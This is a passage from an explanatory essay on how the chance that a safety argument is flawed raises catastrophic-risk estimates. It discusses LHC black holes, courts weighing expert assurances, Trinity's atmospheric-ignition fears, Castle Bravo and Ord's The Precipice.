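Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, rejects such estimates altogether. Crease distinguishes subjective probabilities from established ones, which come from sound principles and recorded frequencies, and thinks it foolish to act on subjective probabilities. But the cosmic-ray record is useful only if cosmic-ray collisions resemble those in a collider closely enough. The chance that they don't is also a subjective probability, and refusing to estimate it amounts to treating it as zero.

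A physicist's blog post, 4gravitons' *LHC Black Holes for the Terminally Un-Reassured* (2023), comes closer to the substantive argument that Ord and colleagues asked for. It calculates what would happen if Hawking radiation didn't exist. If all the energy of a 14 TeV collision went into one black hole, it would weigh about 2.5 × 10⁻²³ kilograms, and its event horizon, from inside which nothing can escape, would have a radius of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵⁰ metres. The black hole would fall back and forth through the Earth and absorb only what it ran into. To double its mass, it would have to travel 5.3 × 10⁷¹ metres, which would take 8 × 10⁶⁷ years according to the post.

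That last step is wrong because the post multiplies the distance in metres by 84.5 minutes, the time for a trip through the Earth and back, as if every metre took that long. Dividing the distance by the length of the round trip first gives about 3 × 10⁶⁰ years, so the published figure is some 25 million times too high. The conclusion still holds by a wide margin, because the universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old.

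The choice of theory is a more serious problem. The calculation uses gravity at its ordinary strength, but if gravity is that weak at short distances, the LHC can't make black holes. The worrying scenarios involve extra dimensions, and in some of those Giddings and Mangano needed evidence from dense stars to rule out a fast-growing black hole.

P(X|not-A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is an average over the possible flaws, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose nine flaws in ten are arithmetic slips that leave the risk at one in a billion, while the tenth is a mistake in the theory that leaves a 1 in 100 chance of disaster. The average is then about 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the mistake in the theory, so proofreading the arithmetic would hardly reduce the risk.

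### Errors in either direction

Several Slashdot readers objected that a mistaken estimate could just as easily be too high as too low. Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. They are right, but their reply shows only that the estimate should be corrected upward, not that the correction is large.

A better objection is that the prior, the probability one would give the catastrophe without the safety argument, may be tiny. In *Dampening theoretical noise by arguing backwards*, Sandberg writes that if an argument is wrong, the risk is usually close to this prior.

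How much a possible flaw changes an estimate depends on the chance we would give the event if the argument were flawed. Suppose a polling model gives one of two candidates a one in a billion chance of winning, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a bug has made the model worthless. Without the model, we might have given the candidate a 50% chance, so the total is about 1 in 2,000, or 500,000 times the model's estimate. Now suppose Bob holds one of a billion lottery tickets, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has rigged the draw. We have no reason to think they rigged it for Bob, so his chance is one in a billion even if the draw is rigged, and the total stays the same.

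One Slashdot reader made the same point with an asteroid. If someone calculates a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that an asteroid will destroy the Earth this month, and there is a 1 in 50 chance that the calculation is wrong, the risk is not 1 in 50. Ord and colleagues cite an expert estimate of about one in a billion per year for large impacts. If we use that estimate for the case where the calculation is wrong, the total risk for the month is about 1 in 600 billion. That is more than 100 million times the calculated risk, but still too small to worry about.

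This chance is harder to estimate for the LHC. One argument for a tiny prior is that nobody would have reason to expect microscopic black holes if the theories that predict them were nonsense, and the same physics predicts that they evaporate. A commenter under Shackel's post was puzzled that critics accepted physicists' first prediction but rejected the second.

That reply works if the theories fail completely, but they might fail only in part. For example, extra dimensions could make black holes possible while the theory of Hawking radiation turned out to be wrong. The reply also doesn't address dangers that no current theory predicts. The security expert Bruce Schneier posted the preprint's abstract on his blog, in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (Schneier, 2009). A reader called corvi42 pointed out there that the risk stays tiny if all the reasonable alternative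 theories also predict a tiny risk, but that someone has to check them.

People who are unsure about the prior have to average over the values they consider possible. Suppose a reader is 90% confident that P(X|not-A) is one in a billion, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 10,000. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the total is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the stated estimate. To keep the error term below the stated estimate, the reader must give the higher value less than a 1 in 1,000 chance. The objection from the prior therefore succeeds for lotteries, where we know why the prior is small. For the LHC it succeeds only for people who are very sure of their prior, and the argument they need to support that prior could also be flawed.

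### Pencils and tomato sauce

Ord and colleagues argue that their method does not forbid dropping a pencil, even though no argument can rule out disaster completely. They see no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the expected losses balance.

Rob Adams, another reader of Schneier's blog, wasn't satisfied and invented the "pencilet" theory, in which dropping a pencil fast enough would turn all matter into pencil. He gave the physicists' case against pencilets a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and pencilets a 10% chance of existing if that case was wrong. With six billion lives at stake, the expected number of deaths is 60,000, though Adams wrote millions.

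The joke relies on the 10% figure, which has no basis. Strangelets and black holes at least come from theories that physicists developed for other reasons. But the joke does expose a real weakness in estimates of P(X|not-A), which a list of imagined disasters can raise without any new evidence. Sandberg had written in April 2008, in *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons*, that people start to assign a risk to a possibility as soon as someone mentions it, even if they have learned nothing about it.

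In a later post, Sandberg applies the formula to alarming papers as well as reassuring ones. If a theorist argues in a paper that disaster is certain, and such papers are right about 1% of the time, the risk is 1% plus whatever risk remains if the paper is wrong. Sandberg takes this as a reason to investigate further, though the danger will probably prove unfounded. But a 1% chance of losing the Earth means 65 million expected deaths, far too many to accept during an investigation. So either society must stop every experiment that a theorist connects with the end of the world or, much more plausibly, such papers are right much less than 1% of the time.

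The LHC's defenders can also use the pencil reply. In *Better safe than sorry*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson jokingly demanded that CERN switch the collider on at once, in case aliens found us without a Higgs boson and enslaved us. In the comments he argued seriously that critics assume, without evidence, that the Earth is more likely to be destroyed if the LHC runs than if it doesn't. The economist Robin Hanson couldn't believe that Aaronson really meant this about immediate destruction. Aaronson conceded that point, but said he had no idea whether civilisation faced a greater risk by 2100 with the LHC or without it, since knowledge from the LHC might help to prevent some other disaster.

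The balancing argument works for pencils because nobody can describe how a pencil would cause or prevent a catastrophe. It works less well for the collider, because critics could describe how it might destroy the Earth, while nobody could say which later disaster its discoveries would prevent. Over a century, the balance between the collider's risks and benefits is much less clear, and Ord and colleagues leave the possible benefits of its discoveries out of their calculation.

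Carroll's example is a jar of tomato sauce, which might contain a mutated virus that would kill everyone. Even if people had opened ten billion jars without a plague, we couldn't infer from that record alone that the risk per jar is much below one in ten billion, which is still 0.65 expected deaths per jar. We open the jar anyway because we know enough about viruses and sauce to put the risk far lower than we could infer from any safety record. This example is a good reply to people who demand certainty, but Ord and colleagues say that a small remaining doubt is acceptable if the error term is small enough compared with the stakes.

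### Whether the paper could be wrong

*Probing the Improbable* is an argument too, so its own method applies to it. Ord and colleagues suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. In the one-in-a-billion example, the total would then be

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

That is a tenth of their corrected figure, but still a hundred times the stated estimate. The reply answers doubts about the method, but there was little reason to doubt it, because the formula follows from the axioms of probability. The two figures of 1 in 1,000 that go into the formula are the doubtful part. The 10⁻⁶ in the reply is calculated from them, so the reply doesn't help if P(X|not-A) is really one in a billion.

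### What the LHC's safe running shows

The LHC has now run for years without causing a catastrophe. This barely helps to decide between the physicists and their critics, because the Earth was nearly certain to survive whether the risk was one in a billion or one in a million. Randall, a reader of Schneier's blog, predicted this in 2009 and thought it a pity that the outcome wouldn't show who had been right about the method.

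The LHC's safe running is better evidence against the highest estimates of the risk. A commenter under Shackel's post reported that the risk claimed in the United States lawsuit against the LHC was closer to 50%, which would make survival only about half as likely as the physicists' estimates do. This evidence is still limited, because nobody would be here to record a catastrophe, and a black hole that needed thousands of years to consume the planet would have done no visible damage yet.

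The detector results are more useful than the fact that we survived. Physicists had predicted what they would see if the LHC made black holes, and 4gravitons reports that they haven't seen it. According to Cartlidge, RHIC had produced no strangelets after ten years. These results make it less likely that colliders can produce black holes or strangelets at all, so they lower P(X|not-A) for those two disasters. However, CERN could only get its results by running the LHC.

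## Using the argument on other risks: law, risk analysis and The Precipice

### Safety claims in court

Opponents of the LHC sued in federal court in Hawaii to stop it, but the court dismissed the suit in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Eric Johnson, a law professor at the University of North Dakota, considered how a judge should decide such a case on its merits. A judge can't check the physics. But if judges refuse to hear these cases, physicists alone decide whether their experiments are safe, and if judges halt whatever they can't follow, anyone can stop a complicated experiment by objecting to it.

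Courts have taken opposite approaches to risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) cites a 1946 ruling on a coal mine that threatened to undermine a railway. The appeals court wrote that it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". A judge who took this literally would have to ban everything, because the error term is never quite zero. In 1997, another court relied on calculated costs and probabilities when it refused to stop the launch of Cassini, a space probe carrying 32.8 kilograms of plutonium.

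Johnson also tried to put a price on the Earth. At $5 million per life, six billion deaths cost $30 quadrillion. Counting every year of life lost until the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable raises the cost to $3.87 septillion. But American tort law awards no damages for death itself, only for things like the losses of surviving relatives, so the damages for an instant end of the world might be zero. Johnson concluded that weighing costs against benefits would hardly help a judge.

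Johnson's alternative, which starts from the argument of Ord and colleagues, is that a court should discount an expert's assurance by the chance that the expert is wrong. A physicist might answer that anyone who suspects a mistake should point it out; Johnson considers this a fair reply to another physicist, but not to people the experiment might kill.

The main text of *The Black Hole Case* misstates the formula as the expert's odds multiplied by the chance that the expert is wrong. For a one-in-a-billion estimate with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, this gives one in a trillion, so allowing for error would lower the estimated risk. A footnote gives the correct formula.

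### An error rate is only a ceiling

In the 2017 chapter, Johnson puts the chance that the LHC's safety assessment is wrong at about 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. Johnson takes both numbers from Ord and colleagues. The 1 in 10 figure is the rate of statistical errors in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, and the 1 in 100 figure is the top of the modelled range for retractions.

Johnson treats these figures as a ceiling on the risk. This is correct, because P(X|not-A) is at most 1, which makes the error term at most P(not-A). But the risk reaches the ceiling only if any flaw in the assessment would make disaster certain. With a 1 in 100 chance of a flaw and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster given a flaw, the error term is 1 in 100,000.

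Johnson says that a mistaken assessment wouldn't make the collider dangerous, but still finds the ceiling "plausibly significant". Mangano's objection applies here too. Every paper with the same error rate has the same ceiling, so a judge can't use the ceiling to decide which experiments to stop.

Johnson recommends that judges look at the people who made the assessment and the kind of argument they used, and doesn't ask them to rely on these numbers. A judge would ask how new the theory is, how many assumptions the argument needs, whether the scientists' careers depend on the answer, and whether colleagues feel free to disagree.

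There is plenty of such evidence about the LHC. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. CERN's 2003 report relied on the theory that any black holes would evaporate through Hawking radiation, and in 2004 a pioneer of that theory questioned it. In 2008 Giddings and Mangano added evidence from white dwarfs. Johnson notes that this evidence rests on eight stars, and that the data for five of them come from a single 2007 paper by astronomers who did not know that anyone would use their work to judge an experiment's safety.

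Johnson says that CERN abandoned the evaporation argument. Ord and colleagues say the 2008 analysis instead starts with that argument and adds two more in case it fails. On their reading, the physicists had one safety argument that clearly failed and another that they reinforced. Three arguments are a small sample, but they are closer to the LHC case than drug charts or biomedical papers are.

Engineers also made a simple mistake with one of the LHC's magnet units, which exploded during a test in 2007. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built the magnet, said engineers had overlooked a basic balance of forces in four reviews.

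All this evidence is about P(not-A), the chance that the safety argument is wrong. Physicists with a stake in the answer can write a careless report about a harmless machine, so a judge who finds the report careless still doesn't know whether the machine is dangerous. Johnson called a disaster unlikely but plausible enough to "give one pause", but took no position on whether a court should stop the LHC. A trial could still be useful, since a judge can order people to hand over documents and answer questions. The judge would also need to ask the experts what would happen if their main argument were wrong.

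### Physicists stop giving numbers

After the trouble over RHIC's published odds, physicists avoided giving any for the LHC. Johnson describes a 2008 talk at CERN where someone praised John Ellis for "very wisely" not using the word probability, and Ellis agreed. CERN's chief scientist told *The New Yorker* that staff had instructions to say the probability of disaster was zero rather than very small. The official wording also became stronger. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance", CERN's safety group found "no conceivable danger", and its scientific policy committee then wrote that the group had provided "proof".

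Physicists had some reason to be careful with these numbers, because they often calculate an upper bound and the public tends to read it as an estimate. A bound of one in a billion means the risk is no higher than that and may be far lower. But replacing the number with zero does not change the chance that the argument behind it is wrong.

Mangano mentioned one number at the Oxford conference, a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Johnson explains in a footnote that this is the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if the LHC could make dangerous black holes, though Johnson introduces it as if it were the chance of disaster. The white dwarf's survival is strong evidence that the LHC can't make such black holes, if Mangano's model of how white dwarfs capture them is right. The chance that the model is wrong is surely far higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

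### What was new for risk analysts

The argument's formula is elementary probability, and risk analysts already had a standard category, model uncertainty, for the possibility that their models were wrong. Ord and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote in 1996 about "demarcation uncertainty", meaning doubt about where a problem's boundaries lie. Nuclear safety analysts use "completeness uncertainty" for doubt about accidents that their assessment leaves out.

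Ord and colleagues combined these concerns into a single question about the whole argument, including its theory and arithmetic. They also separated the chance of a flaw from the chance of disaster given a flaw, which Kent's rule had not done.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg advised analysts not to rely on conservative estimates, which use the most pessimistic values that fit the known data. Such estimates allow for uncertainty about the values in a model, but they don't help if the model has left something out. They also recommended testing a model on smaller disasters. For example, a model of asteroid impacts predicts many small impacts for each large one, and astronomers can count the small ones. Models of vacuum decay can't be tested this way because it has no smaller version.

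Risk managers routinely work with rough probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with those before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, notes that these are often imprecise and contested, and have to come from experts' qualitative judgements. The paper also considers the objection that if tiny probabilities matter, a terrible enough threat could justify banning almost anything. It replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If so, allowing for the chance that the argument behind an estimate is flawed matters much less.

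### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Ord returned to the subject in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future. According to *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the book describes how Manhattan Project scientists feared that an atomic bomb might set off a reaction that would burn away the oceans. They thought this was unlikely, but many worried that their calculations had missed something. As far as anyone knows, nobody told the president about the risk.

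*Book review* (2020), on the blog Bayesian Investor, lists the episode among Ord's examples of experts being careless about tiny risks of catastrophe. A reader objected that the physicists had studied the question seriously. The reply in the comments was that Ord was mainly worried about model error, and that the same group had been wrong about lithium-7 in the Castle Bravo test.

Ord (2022) sets out this comparison in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything before it on Earth. The heat might make nuclei in the air or the sea fuse, and if that released enough energy to ignite the surrounding air or water, the reaction could spread around the world. Further calculations soon convinced Teller and his colleagues that this was impossible, and that it had looked possible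 only because Teller's assumptions were very conservative.

One of the physicists explains in a recording for Web of Stories that the sea was not a serious worry. The heavy hydrogen nuclei in it are so far apart that the energy would disperse before a reaction could get going. The air was more of a concern, because colliding nitrogen nuclei could produce neutrons that would spread the reaction. In their 1946 report, Konopinski and colleagues compared the energy such reactions would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. They found that the losses were always greater, so the reaction would die out. But they wanted further work, because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was unsatisfactory.

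Jason Matheny, as director of the Georgetown research centre CSET, said that physicists did these calculations only after the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. But in Ord's account, physicists began them three years before the test. Matheny may have been thinking of the report's date.

### Castle Bravo

Castle Bravo was an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in March 1954. The bomb's designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the yield was 15. They expected only the lithium-6, about 40% of the lithium in the fuel, to react, and not the lithium-7 that made up the rest.

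Sitaker (2016), in *Lithium fission energy*, quotes an explanation of the mistake. The designers assumed that a lithium-7 nucleus would absorb a neutron and become lithium-8, which takes seconds to decay, far too long to affect an explosion. But when a fast neutron hits lithium-7, the nucleus almost instantly breaks up into helium, tritium and another neutron. Tritium is an excellent fusion fuel, so the lithium-7 added to the explosion.

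Ord and colleagues report that fallout from the Castle Bravo test killed a Japanese fisherman. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026), an essay on the risks of artificial superintelligence and other powerful technologies, also begins with Castle Bravo. Nielsen writes that the fallout caused many deaths, though the number is disputed, and seriously exposed more than a thousand people. The next test, Castle Romeo, yielded 11 megatons, about three times the prediction, which relied on the same false assumption about lithium-7.

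Ord notes that the bomb's designers made a serious mistake even though they had worked on their calculation for much longer than the wartime physicists and knew more about fusion. He thinks we should demand that a calculation like the one about the atmosphere have less than a 1% chance of containing a major error, and doubts that the wartime physicists met this standard. Secrecy had prevented outside review, and the physicists wanted their bomb to work.

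Even 1% is lenient compared with the standard Ord and colleagues applied to the LHC. Under their limit of 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people, a 1% chance of error would be acceptable only if P(X|not-A) were below about 1 in 67,000.

### Whether the comparison is fair

One failure in two calculations is very weak evidence about how often such calculations fail, because people remember Castle Bravo for going wrong. If the two calculations had been picked at random, the failure might suggest an error rate above 1%, since at that rate the chance of at least one failure in two is about 2%. But if Los Alamos made 100 comparable calculations, each with an independent 1% chance of a major error, there was a 63% chance that at least one would fail.

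Ord's report describes other mistakes by nuclear physicists of the period. Enrico Fermi received a Nobel Prize partly for discovering new elements that turned out to be fragments of split uranium. The American bomb programme spent two years considering only slow neutrons, which can't produce a proper explosion, until British scientists pointed out the problem. British and German teams both measured the properties of graphite incorrectly and decided it was no use in a reactor. These examples make Castle Bravo look less like a freak accident, but they don't give an error rate, because Ord doesn't count the calculations that were right.

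The two calculations also had different purposes. The designers of Castle Bravo wanted to predict a yield. Teller and the others wanted to know whether something could happen at all, so they could make pessimistic assumptions and check how large a safety margin remained. The reader who defended them under the *Book review* remembered a margin of about 10⁷ from a 1943 study, and asked how a mistake like the one at Castle Bravo, where the yield was only two to four times the prediction, could overcome it.

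The margin is one person's recollection, but the question is a good one. If the margin was that large, an error of a factor of four would make no practical difference. However, the designers' mistake about lithium-7 was much bigger than a factor of four. They expected almost no energy from it and got at least as much as from lithium-6. A safety margin protects against errors smaller than the margin, and when someone leaves out a reaction altogether, the error has no obvious limit.

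A commenter under *Forestalling atmospheric ignition*, a forum post, argued that the wartime physicists got the right answer by accident. The commenter remembered a tutor sharing an article from the 1980s which reported that some measurements probably used in the calculation were wrong by a factor of a thousand, although physicists at the time believed they were accurate to within 30%. The true values happened to make ignition even less likely. The commenter had no reference for the story and advised readers to give it almost no credence.

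If the story is true, the argument was flawed but the atmosphere was safe anyway (not-A without X). The physicists would still have been far too confident, because their stated uncertainty would not have covered an error of that size in the dangerous direction. A margin of 10⁷ would have covered it, since that is 10,000 times larger than the error.

A reader of the Center for AI Safety newsletter objected that a possible mistake in the calculations was not enough reason to cancel the test, because the atmosphere might also have ignited if nobody had tested the bomb. This is the balancing argument about pencils, and it is weak here because Teller had described how a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Ord makes a more realistic version of the objection. He points out that if Teller had been right, a German bomb could have caused the same disaster, so cancelling the American programme would not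 have removed the danger.

### Runaway warming and natural extinction

Ord applied similar reasoning to climate change while writing *The Precipice*. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord recalls hoping to tell readers not to worry about a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans evaporate and the planet heats by hundreds of degrees. A paper in *Nature* had found that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause this. Ord accepted that the paper was probably right, but thought there was "a limit to how much epistemic warrant" one paper could provide.

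Ord then found that scientists were less certain about a "moist greenhouse", which might add about 40°C. They thought this was unlikely too, but some models suggested it might be possible. For most people the difference between the two would hardly matter. A sound argument that rules out one disaster can therefore fail to reassure people if a similar disaster is still possible.

To estimate natural risk, Ord prefers an argument that doesn't depend on a list of dangers. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction were 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. Ord concludes that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 2,000 per century, including the risk from dangers nobody has discovered.

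Like the cosmic ray argument, this argument is based on past survival, and it has a similar weakness, because nobody would be here to count the centuries if humans had died out. It also assumes that the risk has not been rising, so it doesn't cover recent, human-made dangers such as engineered diseases or rapid warming from fossil fuels.
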